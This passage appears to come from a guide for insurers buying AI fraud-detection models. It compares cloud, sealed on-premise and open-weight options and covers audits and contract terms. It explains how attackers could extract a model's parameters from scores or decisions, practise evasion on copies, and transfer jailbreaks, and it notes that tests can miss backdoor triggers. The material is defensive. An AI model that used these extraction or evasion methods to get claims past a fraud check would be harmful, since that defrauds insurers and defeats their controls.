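Suppose a fraud model is a logistic regression that uses 30 numerical details of a claim, all of which an attacker can choose. If the model returns exact scores, the attacker can work out every parameter from 31 suitable test claims. If it returns only "pay" or "investigate", the attacker needs about 30 searches of ten claims each, or 300 in total. A group that files 20 claims a year would take 15 years to submit that many, while someone with an API account could send them in a few minutes. A real fraud model would be more complicated, but practising on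 a copy would still be far faster than filing claims.

| | Cloud API | Sealed on-premise product | Fine-tuned open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where fraudsters could practise | A vendor account of their own, or a stolen one | A copy at any customer, with help from an insider | The public base model on their own computers |
| What they would see there | Decisions, and scores if the API returns them | Decisions, scores, timing and possibly weights | All the original weights, but not the insurer's changes |
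| Who else could read claims | The vendor and its host | Possibly the vendor, through error reports | Only the insurer, if it secures its server |
| Main controls | Checks on new customers, few scores, linked query limits | Private rules and thresholds, insider controls, fast updates | Transfer tests, a protected weights file, separate checks on claims |

With the cloud API, the insurer should first ask the vendor who can open an account. If the vendor sells only to licensed insurers and verifies them, a fraud group would have to create a convincing front company or steal an employee's credentials. If anyone with a payment card can get a trial account, the group can practise on the same model the insurer uses. The vendor could instead run trials on a different model with made-up claims. The insurer can also restrict scores to its investigators and tell claimants only what they need to know.

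Claims also contain medical and financial details. The insurer should remove any that the model doesn't need before sending a claim, and ask how long the vendor keeps the rest. Questions 6 and 7 also matter if employees or software send claim summaries to a streaming chatbot, which gives an observer much more to measure than a fraud model that returns one short score.

The sealed product keeps claims in the insurer's building, as long as the insurer blocks unnecessary connections to the vendor. But every other customer has a copy to experiment with. A dishonest employee at a small insurer could test thousands of invented claims overnight and sell a list of the ones that work. The vendor might never find out, because the queries wouldn't reach its servers.

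The insurer could make such a list less reliable by adding private rules that use records the other insurer's copy doesn't have. For example, it could compare a repair bill with local prices, or check whether several claimants use the same bank account. If the licence permits it, the insurer can also test its own copy for weaknesses without a query limit.

For the open-weight model, the evidence is mixed on how much practising on the public base model helps an attacker. Musser and colleagues thought attacks might not transfer well between locally fine-tuned versions of a model. Tan and colleagues later found that jailbreaks often did transfer between fine-tuned language models, but they didn't test fraud detection. The insurer should therefore measure the risk on its own model. It could compare how many false claims two groups of testers get past the system, one with the public model and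 one without. If the group with the public model gets many more through, the insurer should rely less on the model's reading of the claimant's text.

This option also makes the insurer responsible for the fine-tuned weights, which may retain details from past claims. The insurer should remove names and account numbers before training and restrict who can copy the weights. Few claimants could exploit these details if the model only returns a score to investigators. The risk would grow if the insurer later used the model to write replies to customers.

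Whatever the insurer chooses, it should investigate a random sample of the claims that the model would pay. If it checked 1 percent of those 180,000 claims, it would investigate 1,800 a year. If 0.5 percent of the claims were fraudulent, it would expect to find nine frauds. If criminals then discovered a weakness and the fraud rate doubled, it would expect to find 18. But the expected number per month would rise only from 0.75 to 1.5, which is too small a change to recognise. Random checks can show a lasting problem, but the insurer also needs targeted checks, such as a search for groups of similar claims just below the threshold.

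If the insurer is mainly concerned about fraud, a cloud API that only verified insurers can use may be safer than a sealed product with hundreds of buyers. If it is more concerned about exposing medical records, either local option has an advantage. The open-weight model makes sense only if the insurer has staff who can test and maintain it. A smaller insurer without such staff would probably be safer with a vendor that answers the questions well.

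### What a buyer can't verify

Some of a vendor's claims are easy to test from the outside, and others depend on records that only the vendor has.

| Vendor's claim | What the buyer can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The API returns no scores | Full responses from its own account | What the vendor's other customers and partners receive |
| Customers have separate caches | Timing tests with two accounts | Servers and settings outside the test |
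| The vendor deletes prompts after 30 days | The policy, and an auditor's check of a sample | Whether every copy has gone |
| The model hasn't changed | A file's hash, or repeated test questions for a cloud API | Small changes to a cloud model that the questions miss |
| Nobody has stolen the weights | Past incident reports and access records | Thefts that nobody noticed |
| The model has no backdoor | Its source, and the results of tests | Triggers that the tests didn't include |

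Independent tests can reduce this dependence. The NSA guidance recommends that outside experts audit AI systems and try to break into them before deployment. An auditor can confirm that the vendor has a procedure for deleting prompts and followed it in a sample of cases, while a tester can show whether an outsider can get scores or weights. A buyer with a high-risk use needs both, and should find out who chose the testers, who paid them and whether the vendor could remove findings from the report.

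The scope of an audit or test and the model version it covered matter as much as the result. An audit of the vendor's offices and cloud accounts may leave out the model, and a test of last year's model may not apply to the current one. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to check a provider's audit for gaps that affect their own use, and to follow up on whether the provider corrected any problems.

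A certificate under one scheme may also not cover much of what another requires. In Bregkou's comparison, 110 of the 247 CSA controls had no equivalent in NIST's risk-management guidance for AI, and 85 had none in the European Union's AI Act. Bregkou explains that those texts cover different matters by design. A vendor that complies with the AI Act may therefore have said little about how it protects its servers.

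### Contract terms and audit rights

A contract can require a vendor to keep its answers true after the sale. The most useful terms turn an answer into a specific duty:

- **Outputs and settings.** The vendor lists what the interface returns and asks before adding scores or new user controls.
- **Model changes.** The vendor gives, for example, 30 days' notice of a new version and keeps the old one available during that time. It can make emergency fixes immediately.
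- **Data and subcontractors.** The vendor names every company that will process the buyer's requests. This would prohibit the secret forwarding that Anthropic alleged against Moonshot and DeepSeek.
- **Suspicion of misuse.** The vendor tells the buyer if it restricts the account or changes the quality of answers, and provides an appeal.
- **Testing.** The buyer and its contractors may test the product within agreed limits, including attempts to extract the model. Without written permission, such tests could breach the licence.
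- **Audit.** The buyer, or an auditor both sides accept, may inspect logs, access records and key management, including those of subcontractors.

The contract also needs to define which events the vendor must report. Musser and colleagues note that people often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. If a face-recognition system fails because someone wears sunglasses, this could be an attack or an ordinary limitation. A duty to report "all vulnerabilities" would therefore lead to disputes. The insurer could instead require the vendor to report within 72 hours if it learns of a repeatable method that gets more than 5 percent of known fraudulent claims past the model, or if anyone outside an agreed list obtains the weights.

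Audit rights are most useful for claims the buyer can't test, such as those about who has opened the weights file. Providers with many customers may refuse individual inspections because each visit could expose other customers' data. A group of buyers could instead appoint one auditor, or accept a recent third-party report with the right to ask further questions. A small company may not be able to negotiate either, but it can still compare vendors' published terms, run its own tests on outputs and timing, and limit what it sends.

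Contracts can't undo a leak. Mistral knew which customer's employee had released its model, but the weights were already public. The buyer should therefore ask for remedies that help it keep working, such as a replacement model, a refund, or the right to leave early with its data and fine-tuning examples. It should also plan how to operate without the model for a few days. The insurer, for instance, could send large claims to investigators and keep paying small ones under simple rules.
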